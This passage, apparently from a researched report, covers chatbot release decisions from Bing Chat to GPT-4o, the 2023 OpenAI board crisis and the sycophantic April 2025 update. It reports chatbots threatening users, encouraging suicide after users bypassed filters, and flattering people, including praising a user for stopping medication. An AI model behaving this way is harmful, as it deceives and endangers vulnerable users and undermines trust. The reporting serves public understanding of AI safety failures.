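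Microsoft began to relax the limits four days later, first to six exchanges per conversation and 60 a day, and eventually to 30 and 300. Thirty exchanges was twice the length at which Microsoft had said the trouble began. In the meantime, the company had made other changes, including revising the hidden instructions and letting users choose a conversational style. Hostile replies became much rarer, but in early 2024 users found prompts that made the same product, by then called Copilot, threaten them and encourage suicide. Microsoft said these users had deliberately bypassed its filters.

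Microsoft continued the wider release while it made these repairs. On 22 February, five days after it imposed the limits, it brought the chatbot to phones, according to Associated Press' *Despite strange A.I. behavior and major fixes Microsoft is bringing its Bing* (2023). Fortune reported in mid-March that Microsoft had opened it to everyone, although the company did not formally end the waiting list until May. Microsoft also used the waiting list to promote its products, moving people up the queue if they made Bing and its Edge browser their defaults and installed the Bing app.

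### An earlier complaint from India

Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, told Roose that it was good to have such conversations in the open. Fortune quoted him as saying, "These are things that would be impossible to discover in the lab." He was partly right, because Bing Chat could not have threatened von Hagen over his post until the post was online and the software could find it.

But Microsoft had already received a report of the same behaviour from outside the lab. In November 2022, a user in India who posted as Deepa Gupta wrote on a Microsoft support forum about an exchange with a test version of the chatbot. When Gupta threatened to report it, the chatbot replied that nobody would listen and added, "You are irrelevant and doomed." Another user wrote that Microsoft should either remove the bot or fix it completely. According to Semafor, the customer service representative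 who answered did not seem to know what the product was and asked whether this was "a Bing issue".

Gupta's post appeared eleven weeks before the launch. Iterative deployment is meant to produce warnings like this, but they are only useful if they reach someone who can change the product. The support forum was a poor way to collect safety reports because its staff had not heard of the test.

### The Deployment Safety Board

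Microsoft and OpenAI had a formal procedure for checking models before anyone outside the companies used them, which Microsoft described in a paper for the UK's AI Safety Summit in late 2023. Their joint Deployment Safety Board, whose review process dates from 2021, must review any model above agreed levels of capability before its first release or before either company puts it into a product. Staff from both companies document the risks they have found, how they measured them and what they have done about them, including the results of adversarial testing. Microsoft then separately reviews the finished product, since filters and other safeguards can change how a model behaves.

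Microsoft listed GPT-4 among the models that had gone through the joint review. It also wrote that experts had red-teamed Bing Chat in "numerous rounds" before the preview, and that other testers had looked for problems in ordinary use. If so, the testers either missed Sydney's behaviour or did not think it serious enough to delay the launch.

A Microsoft team could put a model in front of users without the board's consent, because Microsoft ran OpenAI's models on its own machines and had a licence to use them. Everyone involved also worked for a company that stood to gain from a release. The Federation of American Scientists' *How Do OpenAI’s Efforts To Make GPT-4 “Safer” Stack Up* noted that NIST, the US government's standards agency, had published guidance on managing AI risks in January 2023, but that guidance was voluntary.

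In late 2022, Microsoft tested an early GPT-4 with Bing users in India without the board's approval. Microsoft's account of this test has changed. When Gupta's complaint attracted attention in February 2023, the company said that Sydney was an old codename for a chat feature based on earlier models. In 2024, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, said that some OpenAI staff thought Microsoft had put a new and inadequately tested GPT-4 into Bing. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* reported that Microsoft's spokesman, Frank Shaw, denied this and said the tests in India had not used GPT-4. Microsoft later confirmed that they had, according to Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims*.

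OpenAI's board did not hear about the test from Altman. Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #16* quotes an account by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz, published in The New Yorker in April 2026. Tasha McCauley, one of the directors, was leaving a board meeting when an employee asked whether she knew about "the breach" in India. Altman had briefed the directors for many hours without mentioning it. Jacob Hilton, then a researcher at OpenAI, said the breach "was kind of completely ignored".

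Madhyamam's summary of the same article adds that OpenAI had advised Microsoft against the test. This is hard to reconcile with its statement that OpenAI's leadership did not know about the test at the time, and the advice may have concerned the February launch instead. The central fact is much more certain, because Microsoft first denied it and then admitted it. It is unclear which model Gupta was talking to. The complaint dates from about the time of the GPT-4 test, so it may have been an early warning about the model that Microsoft launched in February.

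According to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a DeepLearning.AI summary of reporting by the journalist Keach Hagey, Altman told OpenAI's directors that winter that the safety board had approved three "somewhat controversial" additions to GPT-4. Toner later learned that it had approved only one. A similar dispute over another model in 2023 added to the directors' distrust of Altman.

### Google's response

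Google had announced its own conversational model, LaMDA, in 2021 but had let the public try it only in restricted demonstrations. CNBC reported in December 2022 that Jeff Dean, the head of Google's AI research, had told staff that wrong answers would damage Google's reputation more than a start-up's, so Google was moving more cautiously. But ChatGPT threatened the search business that funded Google's other work, and the company's managers had reportedly declared a "code red" that month.

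Google announced Bard, a chatbot built on LaMDA, on 6 February 2023, one day before Microsoft's event. Several news outlets concluded that Google had rushed the announcement to get ahead of Microsoft. Bard was not ready for the public, and Google gave it only to selected testers at first.

Google's advertisement for Bard showed the chatbot generating a false statement that the James Webb Space Telescope had taken the first pictures of a planet outside the solar system. Another telescope had done so in 2004. Reuters reported the mistake on 8 February, and Google's parent company, Alphabet, lost about $100 billion in market value that day. A Google presentation in Paris on the same day also disappointed investors, so the error may not explain the whole fall.

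Microsoft's demonstration of Bing had also contained mistakes, including wrong figures in a summary of a company's financial results. In Popular Science's *Microsoft's take on AI-powered search struggles with accuracy*, Chinmay Hegde, who teaches engineering at New York University, said he was "shocked" that Microsoft had recorded a demonstration full of inaccurate information. He thought the company had launched far too early. Fortune reported that users were collecting Bing's "failure cases" for further study. Yet Microsoft's shares did not fall as Google's had. Investors seem to have punished Google mainly for appearing to be behind, and such pressure gives a company more reason to release sooner than to test for longer.

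Nadella openly welcomed the pressure on Google and wanted the company to respond. On the day of the Bing launch, he told The Verge that he hoped Google would "come out and show that they can dance", and added: "I want people to know that we made them dance." Executives often taunt their competitors, and the remark isn't evidence of how well or badly Microsoft had tested its product. But Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, was trying to provoke a rival even though OpenAI had warned in its Charter against competition that left too little time for safety.

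Google's employees were among the harshest critics of Bard. Bloomberg interviewed 18 current and former workers and reviewed internal documents, and reported in April 2023 that staff who tried the chatbot before its release had called it "a pathological liar". One wrote that its advice on landing a plane would lead to a crash. Another said its answers about scuba diving could cause serious injury or death. In February an employee posted an internal message, seen by nearly 7,000 people, that called Bard "worse than useless" and asked Google not to launch it.

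Bloomberg reported that Google's safety reviewers concluded in March that Bard was not ready because it could cause harm, and that Jen Gennai, who led the company's responsible-innovation group, overruled them. Gennai disputed this, saying she had added to the reviewers' list of risks and passed it to senior managers, who approved a limited, experimental launch with extra safeguards. Google opened Bard to people on a waiting list in the United States and Britain on 21 March.

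Bloomberg also reported that Gennai had told colleagues that releasing products faster might require some compromises. Products still had to meet the full standard for child safety, but a fairness score of 80% or 85% might be enough for a launch, where the company might once have aimed for 99%. This is better evidence of commercial pressure than the launch date, because it describes lowering a standard to release products faster.

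### Weighing the harm against the benefit

Nobody has shown that Bing Chat or Bard caused serious harm in these months. Some users were frightened, and the false murder accusation could have damaged the reporter's reputation if anyone had believed it. But Bing Chat could only search the web and write text, so it could not carry out its threats. Microsoft had kept the preview smaller than ChatGPT's launch and acted within ten days. Supporters of iterative deployment could reasonably call this a success. While the consequences were still mild, millions of people learned that a fluent chatbot can be unstable, and Microsoft learned to test long conversations.

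Gupta's complaint weakens this argument, because Microsoft could have learned about the hostile replies from a few users in India. The public launch mainly added embarrassment, which made the company act on a fault that someone had already reported. Bad publicity can push a company to fix failures that people share in screenshots, such as declarations of love, but it would have done much less about a model that helped someone plan a crime without anyone else noticing.

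The evidence of commercial pressure also varies across the three decisions. In India, Microsoft skipped a required review, but no one has published a reason, and carelessness is as likely as haste. In February, Microsoft had an obvious commercial reason to hurry and reportedly ignored a warning from OpenAI, but it said it had completed the reviews. At Google, staff accounts and internal documents describe both the changed standard and the reason for it, though the company gave a different account of the decision.

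Google's move away from caution probably had the largest effect. Google had lost little by being cautious while no other company offered the public a good chatbot, but within four months of ChatGPT's launch it released Bard, which its own reviewers reportedly considered unready. It still showed some caution by using a waiting list and calling Bard an experiment. But OpenAI and Anthropic could no longer expect the richest company in the field to hold its models back while they took more time over theirs.

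## The removal and return of Sam Altman in November 2023

On Friday 17 November 2023, OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed Altman as chief executive. By the night of Tuesday 21 November he had been reinstated, and three of the four directors who had removed him were leaving. OpenAI had designed the board to be able to overrule the business, and these five days were the hardest test of whether it could.

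### What the board could do

The nonprofit controlled the capped-profit company that employed OpenAI's staff and sold ChatGPT. OpenAI's directors chose new directors themselves, whereas shareholders in an ordinary company elect the directors and can replace them. Microsoft had committed $13 billion but had no board seat or vote, so it had no formal way to protect the chief executive.

The directors owed their duty to a mission rather than to investors. When it announced the dismissal, OpenAI (2023) said the board's "fundamental governance responsibility" was to advance that mission and preserve the principles of the Charter. Toner, McCauley and Adam D'Angelo, who runs the question-and-answer site Quora, were independent directors and held no shares. Altman, Brockman and Sutskever held the other three seats. The independent directors therefore needed an insider's vote to remove Altman, and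 Sutskever voted with them.

The independent directors had other jobs and depended largely on Altman to tell them what the company was doing. They seem to have had little staff to check what he said. According to GeekWire, Nadella acknowledged in court that he knew of no full-time employees at the nonprofit before March 2026.

### The complaints about Altman's candour

The board said that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with it and that this had hindered its ability to do its job. It gave no examples, but several emerged later, mostly from the directors and from sworn testimony.

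Toner said in 2024 that the directors had learned of ChatGPT's launch on Twitter (Fortune, 2024). She and McCauley repeated this under oath. McCauley called it "extremely concerning" that a major release could happen without the board's knowledge, while Toner said she was used to the board being poorly informed. Altman replied that ChatGPT was a research preview built on existing technology and that the board had been discussing a chat product for months, according to GeekWire. He accepted that he had probably not emailed the directors about the release. His defence is consistent with how little OpenAI expected of the launch. But a board that learns of a product only after its release cannot ask beforehand whether anyone is ready to monitor it.

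Toner also said that Altman had not disclosed his involvement in OpenAI's startup fund and had several times given the board inaccurate information about safety processes, PYMNTS reported. Microsoft's unapproved test in India and the dispute over the GPT-4 approvals had already damaged the directors' trust in him. Toner has also accused him of misleading other directors to have her removed from the board over her 2023 paper.

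Much of the board's evidence came from Altman's senior colleagues. Sutskever testified that he spent about a year gathering material at the board's request. In a document reportedly 52 pages long, he described a "consistent pattern of lying" and accused Altman of setting executives against one another, according to The Indian Express. Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, also supplied material.

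The allegation most directly connected with release decisions came from Murati's deposition, which was played in court on 6 May 2026. She said Altman had falsely told her that OpenAI's legal department had decided a new model did not need to go through the Deployment Safety Board. Peters reported in *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn't trust Sam Altman's words* that Murati made sure the model went through the review anyway. When lawyers asked whether Altman had been candid with her by autumn 2023, she answered "Not always," as quoted by Harrison Dupré (2026) in *Under Threat of Perjury*.

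Murati now runs a competing AI company, but she was testifying under oath about a conversation she took part in. If her account is accurate, the chief executive tried to get a model past a required safety step by misreporting legal advice, and the step was kept because one executive checked his claim. The obvious motive is an earlier launch, though that is an inference.

The removal was not a dispute over safety alone. Emmett Shear, who briefly replaced Altman, said publicly that the board had not acted over any specific safety disagreement. WilmerHale, a law firm hired by the new board, concluded in March 2024 that the cause was a breakdown of trust, not concern about product safety or the pace of development. OpenAI published only a summary of that investigation. Microsoft had a similar understanding during the crisis. In an email of 19 November, published in *The fate of civilization is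 at stake* (Internal Tech Emails, 2026), Scott wrote that Sutskever had been at odds with Altman "over a variety of issues". Still, some of the disputed statements were about safety reviews, and directors cannot supervise releases if they cannot rely on such statements.

### How the removal came undone

The directors told Murati on Thursday night that she would be interim chief executive. She called Nadella and Scott on Friday, 10 to 15 minutes before the board told Altman. Toner later said the directors had kept the plan secret because they expected Altman to do everything he could to stop them if he found out. The secrecy kept him from organising in advance but also left the board with no allies when the news broke. Brockman lost his board seat and resigned within hours, and the head of research, Jakub Pachocki, resigned after him.

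On Saturday evening, Nadella sent Altman a plan from Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, to create a subsidiary called Microsoft RAI Inc. to "support Sam in whatever way is needed". RAI stood for "responsible artificial intelligence". Smith wrote that the papers were ready to file when the Washington State office opened on Monday, and Altman replied "kk". NDTV, however, carried a report that the subsidiary already existed on Saturday morning.

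Nadella confirmed in a deposition that Microsoft put the cost of taking on OpenAI's team at about $25 billion, including compensation and the unvested equity that employees normally lose if they leave. Atkins (2026) reported in *Microsoft CEO Defends Role In OpenAI's Rehiring Of Altman* that Nadella acknowledged in court an offer of up to $29 billion. Either figure is roughly twice Microsoft's total commitment to OpenAI.

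On Sunday the board replaced Murati with Shear, a co-founder of the video-streaming site Twitch. That night Nadella announced that Microsoft was ready to hire Altman and his colleagues. Fortune (2023) wrote on Monday that Altman and Brockman "now work for Microsoft", although neither started there.

Nearly all of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees then threatened to follow them to Microsoft. More than 750 signed a letter saying they might resign and go there, according to *Mira Murati's deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman's ouster*. Many also had money at stake. The investment firm Thrive Capital had been arranging to buy employees' shares at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and Altman's removal put that sale in doubt.

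It is hard to tell how much the employees were moved by loyalty and how much by money. Scott wrote over the weekend that a "whole horde" of them had contacted Altman and Brockman to promise their support and say they would resign. His email predates Microsoft's public offer, so the offer did not start the revolt. But the offer made the threat to resign much more believable, because employees who left would ordinarily have lost a fortune in shares, and Microsoft was proposing to replace those shares.

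The offer also took away the board's last resort, which was to let OpenAI collapse. The New York Times reported that Toner had told executives that OpenAI's destruction could be consistent with its mission. A board with no duty to investors could take that position if the collapse would stop the company's work. But most of the staff would have left the directors with an almost empty company and continued the work at Microsoft, which already had a licence to OpenAI's technology and was not controlled by a nonprofit.

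Sutskever confirmed in court that the remaining directors also met Anthropic about a merger in which Anthropic would have taken over OpenAI's leadership. He was "not excited" about it. The 2019 contract also gave Microsoft approval rights over any merger, so this option probably depended on Microsoft too. Sutskever eventually voted to bring Altman back. He testified that he cared about the company and feared it would not survive otherwise.

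The directors contributed to their own defeat. They removed a popular chief executive with a brief statement and did not publish the evidence, and neither Murati nor Sutskever explained to the staff why they had helped. Nadella complained that he could not get a specific explanation either, and called the board's conduct "amateur city". A well-prepared board might have kept more of the staff, but it would still have had to persuade them to give up a share sale for the sake of the mission when a richer employer was ready to hire them.

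### Did Nadella press for Altman's return?

Nadella testified on 11 May 2026 that he never demanded Altman's reinstatement. He said he wanted continuity for Microsoft's customers and feared that many employees would leave. Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI 'amateur city' in Musk-Altman feud* reports that he described the plan to hire Altman and Brockman as a way to "hang on to the band" and keep them from starting a rival company or joining Google or Musk's xAI. In his deposition, he said hiring them was not his preferred outcome.

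McCauley remembered it differently, testifying that to the best of her recollection Nadella "wanted to restore things to as they had been" and the directors disagreed. Altman's messages from the time support her account. AIChief reports that during the night of 19–20 November, Altman told Murati that he and Nadella had told D'Angelo a proposed arrangement for the board "doesn't work". At about 2:30 a.m. he asked Murati for news because "satya and others" were anxious. Altman had reasons to exaggerate Nadella's support, but he was writing privately to someone who could have checked his claims.

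The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. Nadella could have made clear which result he wanted without using the word "demand", and the offer to employ the whole staff put more pressure on the directors than a demand would have.

The choice of new directors is better documented. On 21 November Altman asked Nadella, Scott and Smith for their views on candidates, and GeekWire published the names after the court released them in 2026. Scott gave Diane Greene, a former head of Google's cloud business, a "strong, strong no". Nadella admitted objecting to her and to Bing Gordon, a former Amazon director, because of their ties to companies competing with Microsoft in AI. He suggested Sue Desmond-Hellmann, a former head of the Gates Foundation, who joined the board the following March.

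Nadella pointed out that Altman had started these discussions and that the board could have ignored him. Microsoft did not get everything it wanted either, since Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, joined the board although Smith thought he was "too risky". Even so, Microsoft was an investor screening directors of a charity that was meant to be independent of it, partly to keep out people associated with its competitors. When Musk's lawyer asked why none of Nadella's suggestions had a background in safety, Nadella answered that he hadn't thought safety was the problem and had wanted directors mature enough to make sure that OpenAI "doesn't blow up".

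### Governance after the crisis

Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce, chaired the new board, and Summers and D'Angelo were its other members. Altman returned as chief executive but did not rejoin the board until March 2024. On 20 November, Nadella had said that "surprises are bad" and signalled a larger role for Microsoft in OpenAI's governance (Jones, 2023, *After being blindsided by Sam Altman firing, Satya Nadella vows OpenAI governance changes*). Microsoft received a seat on the board as a non-voting observer. It gave up the seat in July 2024, while competition authorities were examining the partnership, and said that the new board had made enough progress.

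The October 2025 restructuring changed the nonprofit's position again. People Matters wrote that the restructuring "preserved nonprofit oversight", whereas GeekWire called the nonprofit a minority shareholder in a company it had once controlled. Both are partly right, because the nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, owns only about a quarter of the shares but has special rights to appoint and remove the company's directors.

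The two boards have nearly the same members. Taylor testified that the foundation had eight directors and that all except Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, also sat on the company's board. Altman is on both. Kolter chairs the foundation's Safety and Security Committee. Under terms that Delaware's attorney general set in 2025, the committee can halt a release even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it.

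This power is more precise than the old board's. The directors of 2023 could dismiss the chief executive, a drastic step that threatened the value of everyone's shares. Kolter's committee can stop one model and leave the rest of the company intact, so its decisions should provoke less resistance. Kolter also doesn't sit on the company's board, so he has no direct duty to its shareholders. But the committee still needs executives to tell it the truth. The foundation's wealth also now consists largely of OpenAI shares, so a damaging fight with management would reduce it.

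### The Musk trial

The testimony about these five days came out in Musk's lawsuit against Altman, Brockman, OpenAI and Microsoft, which went to trial in Oakland, California, in late April 2026. Musk mainly claimed that OpenAI's leaders had breached a charitable trust, a legal obligation to use donations for a charitable purpose. He also claimed that they had unjustly enriched themselves and that Microsoft had helped with the breach. He wanted up to $150 billion paid to the nonprofit, Altman and Brockman removed, and the for-profit company dismantled.

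On 18 May, nine jurors took less than two hours to decide unanimously that Musk had sued too late. The jury was only advisory, but the judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, accepted its finding the same day. "I think there's a substantial amount of evidence to support the jury's finding," she said, according to Michigan Public's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026).

Musk had three years to sue for breach of charitable trust and two for unjust enrichment, according to The Free Press Journal's *'The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits'*. He sued in 2024, and the cut-off dates were August 2021 and August 2022 respectively, according to International Business Times' *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026). He argued that he understood the extent of OpenAI's change only in 2023. OpenAI answered that he should have known much earlier, and the jury agreed.

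The verdict form, reproduced in The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss, calls verdict a "calendar technicality"* (2026), shows that jurors answered only the questions about timing. They did not decide whether Musk's donations had created a charitable trust or whether anyone had breached it. The claim against Microsoft was dismissed with the others, and Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* noted that the jury never reached the question of whether Microsoft had aided a breach. Musk said he would appeal.

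The jury also did not have to decide whether the board was right to remove Altman, or whether Murati or Nadella had told the truth. Gonzalez Rogers restricted questions about the 2025 restructuring because it happened after Musk sued. The verdict therefore left OpenAI's current structure in place without testing it.

The trial evidence is more relevant to release decisions than the verdict is. In her notes from 2022, Murati recorded that the goal people at OpenAI mentioned most that year was $100 million in revenue. She testified that Altman had told her OpenAI needed to reach it to keep receiving Microsoft's investments, and the company responded by expanding its sales team. In January 2023, Altman asked Nadella when he would like ChatGPT's paid subscription to start. Nadella replied, "Overall getting this in place sooner is best." These exchanges are direct evidence that Microsoft's money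 came with pressure to bring in revenue, although neither mentions cutting a safety test to do it.

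## GPT-4o: shortened testing in 2024 and a flattering update in 2025

OpenAI released GPT-4o on 13 May 2024, six months after Altman returned as chief executive. The "o" stands for "omni", because a single model handles text, images and sound. OpenAI offered it to both free users and subscribers, so most people using ChatGPT were soon using GPT-4o. To launch on time, the company fitted its tests for catastrophic risks into one week. A year later, it released an update to GPT-4o that flattered people. It released the update partly because users in a trial had liked it.

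### One week of tests

GPT-4o was OpenAI's first big chance to apply its Preparedness Framework, introduced in December 2023. In July 2024, The Washington Post reported that some members of the safety team had felt pressure to rush the tests to meet a launch date set by OpenAI's leaders. According to the article, OpenAI had invited employees to a party to celebrate the model before testing began. "We basically failed at the process," said one of three people who described the events anonymously.

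A representative of the preparedness team, also unnamed, said he had realised in April that time would be tight and had agreed a fallback plan with Murati and other leaders. If the tests found anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested. The team held dry runs and booked human evaluators in several cities, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars. It also warned the Safety Advisory Group that it would have little time to study the results. The representative said a week was long enough to complete the tests but admitted the timing had been "squeezed" and that the team had told itself never to do it that way again.

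OpenAI spokesperson Lindsey Held said the company "didn't cut corners on our safety process", though the launch had been stressful. The company had held back some multimedia features for further safety work and would allow more time in future.

The fallback plan was sensible because a bad test result would have changed which model OpenAI launched without moving the date, so the testers had less reason to play down a bad result. But the plan also shows how firmly the date was fixed. OpenAI's leaders have not publicly explained why they chose that date. Competition is a likely reason, since Google's annual developer conference opened the next day.

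OpenAI published GPT-4o's system card in August, almost three months after the launch. More than 100 outside red teamers had tested versions of the model from March to June, so some of the testing took place after its public release. OpenAI rated the model a low risk for cyberattacks, biological threats and acting autonomously. It rated persuasion "medium", the highest level at which OpenAI's safety framework then allowed a release. In the persuasion tests, GPT-4o's political messages were no more convincing than human writing overall, but were more convincing in three of twelve cases.

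The press account is unusually good evidence that a launch date shortened a safety step, because a member of the responsible team confirmed it. Employees expected GPT-4o to pass, and under the rules of the time it did, so the account does not show that OpenAI released a model that had failed. The tests checked whether the model could help with weapons and cyberattacks, so another month of testing would probably have revealed little about the trouble GPT-4o later caused. The system card did contain a hint of that trouble. Some early testers had spoken to the model as if they were attached to it, and one told it, "This is our last day together." OpenAI said it would study emotional reliance further.

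### The promised fifth of OpenAI's computing

In July 2023, OpenAI set up a Superalignment team to work out how people could control AI systems much more intelligent than themselves. Sutskever led it with Jan Leike, an alignment researcher. The company promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, to be used over four years.

The promise was smaller than it sounds because the 20% applied to a fixed amount of computing. A fifth of OpenAI's 2023 capacity of about 0.2 gigawatts is 0.04 gigawatts, which is roughly 2% of the 1.9 or so gigawatts it had by 2025. The comparison is rough, since "secured" may have included computing that OpenAI had ordered but not yet received. The company also didn't say how it would spread the computing over the four years, so outsiders could not check whether it was on schedule.

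Kahn reported in Fortune in May 2024 that the team had never come close to getting its 20%. About half a dozen people familiar with the team's work told him that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down its requests for GPUs. Those refusals are a problem even though these sources may have judged the promise by a stricter schedule than OpenAI intended.

Leike resigned within days of the GPT-4o launch. He wrote on X that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about the company's priorities for some time, and that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". He wanted OpenAI to spend much more of its effort on security, monitoring and preparing for the next generations of models. He wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". Altman answered that Leike was right and that OpenAI had a lot more to do. Sutskever left the same week, and OpenAI moved the rest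 of the team to other parts of the company.

Leike soon joined Anthropic, a competitor, but Kahn's sources independently supported his complaint about computing power. William Saunders, a research engineer who had left in February, also described "rushed and not very solid" safety work done to meet a product's shipping date.

A shortage of computing can weaken safety work even if no one cancels a test. GPUs running long-term safety experiments can't be used to serve subscribers or train the next model, and managers under pressure to do both will find it easy to postpone the experiments. OpenAI has since accepted a large recurring cost to monitor its current models. It added this monitoring after the Hugging Face break-in and described it in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Leike's team was doing a different kind of safety work, preparing for models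 that did not yet exist.

### How OpenAI trained ChatGPT to flatter

A sycophantic chatbot pleases the user at the expense of a good answer, typically by flattering them or agreeing too readily. In late April 2025, ChatGPT suddenly became much more sycophantic. It praised poor ideas, and in one widely shared exchange it congratulated a user who said they had stopped taking their medication.

OpenAI explained the problem twice. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had relied too much on short-term feedback. A longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), appeared on 2 May and described how OpenAI trains and tests its updates. Willison (2025) called the first account "relatively thin" but compared the second to a good engineering report on a service failure.

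OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT since its launch. For each one, it first trained a model on good answers written by people or other models. It then used reinforcement learning, as it had for the first ChatGPT, and scored each answer on measures such as whether it was correct, helpful and safe, whether it followed the company's published rules for model behaviour (the Model Spec), and whether users liked such answers. Each measure had a weight, and training made the model more likely to produce answers with a high combined score.

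The April update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial when OpenAI tested them separately. They included better use of what ChatGPT remembers from earlier conversations, fresher data and a new reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under ChatGPT's answers. This feedback is useful because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but people also tend to favor answers that agree with them. OpenAI concluded that the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

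Suppose a user describes a bad business plan to the model, and the main reward is higher for an honest answer, but the reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings is higher for a flattering one.

| | Honest answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| Main reward | 8 | 6 |
| Expected thumbs reward | 4 | 9 |
| Combined score, thumbs weighted at 10% | 7.6 | 6.3 |
| Combined score, thumbs weighted at 40% | 6.4 | 7.2 |

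Training favours the honest answer with the smaller weight and the flattering answer with the larger one, although neither answer has changed and the main reward is still higher for the honest one. OpenAI did not publish its actual weights. A model trained on many such comparisons would learn a general habit of pleasing people, which is why the effect went beyond compliments. OpenAI wrote that the updated model also validated doubts, fuelled anger, encouraged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. Memory made the flattery worse in some cases, although the company had no evidence that it did so broadly.

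### The decision to launch the update

Before the launch, OpenAI ran automated tests of the model's abilities and behaviour, and the results generally looked good. It also ran an A/B test, in which it gave a small number of people the new version and compared their ratings, preferences and usage patterns with those of other users. The people who tried the new version seemed to like it.

OpenAI has experienced staff talk to each new model, a step it informally calls a "vibe check". A few of these expert testers said that the updated model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, and some were concerned about its tone and style. Nobody had explicitly asked them to look for sycophancy, although staff had been discussing that risk in GPT-4o for a while, and none of the tests required for a launch measured it. The safety tests that could block a release dealt mostly with malicious users, and OpenAI had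 not yet brought its research on emotional reliance into the process.

OpenAI therefore had to decide whether to rely on good metrics or on the impressions of a few experts. It launched the update "due to the positive signals from the users who tried out the model", and later called that decision "the wrong call".

The A/B test was a poor check for flattery. OpenAI had trained the model partly to earn thumbs-up ratings and then used the same kind of rating to judge whether the training had worked, so a flattering model would do well in both training and testing. A short trial also cannot show how months of agreement affect someone, and an average can hide serious harm to a small number of people.

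The New York Times reported in November 2025 that the version that won the trial, known inside OpenAI as HH, also made people more likely to return each day. If so, the flattery improved a measure that matters a great deal to a company that sells subscriptions. OpenAI's own reviews don't mention a deadline or a competitor, and the company may sincerely have believed it was giving people what they wanted. OpenAI also broke none of its own rules, because the expert testers had no power to stop a launch.

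The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, complaints and internal data had convinced OpenAI that something was wrong, and that night it changed the hidden instructions ChatGPT receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The quick repair supports Turley's argument that a company can withdraw an update that goes wrong. But 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, so even in a few days the faulty version reached a very large number of them.

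OpenAI then changed its launch process. It promised to treat personality, deception, unreliability and invented facts as possible reasons to block a release, even when the evidence was a tester's impression and the A/B results were good. It said it would add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing and sometimes let volunteers try a model first. It also acknowledged that it had not focused enough on people who asked ChatGPT for deeply personal advice. Under the new rule, the testers' unease in April could have stopped the update, although OpenAI's managers would still have had to decide to hold back a popular product.

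### The Raine case and later lawsuits

In August 2025, Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI and Altman in San Francisco over the death of their 16-year-old son, Adam, who killed himself that April after months of conversations with ChatGPT. They allege that GPT-4o encouraged him to depend on it, discouraged him from confiding in his family and helped him plan his death. They also allege that Altman brought the model's 2024 launch forward to get ahead of Google, cutting the planned safety testing from months to a week. In an amended complaint, they accused OpenAI of weakening its rules on conversations about self-harm before Adam's death.

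Adam died two weeks before the flattering update, so the case concerns the ordinary GPT-4o, a version like the one OpenAI restored when it withdrew the update. On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations. Microsoft had found a similar weakness in Bing Chat two and a half years earlier and limited the length of conversations. OpenAI set no comparable limit for people in distress, who may talk to a chatbot for hours.

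OpenAI denied responsibility in its answer to the court in November 2025. It said that Adam had been at risk before he used ChatGPT, and that he had broken its terms of use and got around its protections. It also said that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times.

Seven more lawsuits followed in California that month. Four concerned suicides, and in the other three, the plaintiffs alleged that ChatGPT had contributed to delusions or other psychological harm. In December, the estate of Suzanne Adams, a Connecticut woman whose son had killed her and then himself, sued both OpenAI and Microsoft. The estate alleges that ChatGPT reinforced the son's paranoid beliefs, and that Microsoft approved GPT-4o's release knowing that OpenAI had cut the testing short. By the end of 2025, no court had decided whether any of these claims were true. Proving that ChatGPT caused the harm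 will be difficult, because people in crisis may turn to a chatbot more often and the same logs can show both warnings and harmful replies.

In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users, or 1.2 million of about 800 million people, had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. It estimated that 0.07%, or about 560,000, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. These figures do not show that ChatGPT made anyone worse. About one American adult in twenty reports serious thoughts of suicide in a given year, so any service this large will reach many people in danger. But a fault affecting only a small fraction of these vulnerable users can still affect thousands of people.

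### Users who wanted GPT-4o back

OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in ChatGPT on 7 August 2025. Many users protested that the new model was cold, and some said they had lost a friend. Within about a day, Altman promised to restore GPT-4o for paying subscribers. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026 and said only 0.1% of users still chose it each day.

People preferred GPT-4o for its writing style and the work they had built around it, among other reasons, and some found comfort in it. But it was less safe than the updated GPT-5 for people in distress. In October 2025, OpenAI had mental health experts compare the two models, and they found 39% to 52% fewer undesirable answers from the updated GPT-5, depending on the type of conversation. The warmth that users missed was probably hard to separate from the agreeableness that worried the experts.

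Unlike the pressure of a launch date, this pressure comes from the people the safeguards are meant to protect. A cautious company loses their goodwill, and a competitor can offer them what they miss. The New York Times reported that in October 2025 Turley told staff that OpenAI faced its greatest competitive pressure yet, that the safer chatbot was not connecting with users, and that the company wanted 5% more daily users by the end of the year. That month, Altman also announced a version of ChatGPT that could behave more like what people had liked about GPT-4o. According to The Wall Street Journal, Altman called for "better use of user signals" in his "code red" memo in December. The same general source of feedback had contributed to the April failure. OpenAI had tests for sycophancy by then, so the risk was smaller, but it still had a commercial reason to train its models on people's approval.

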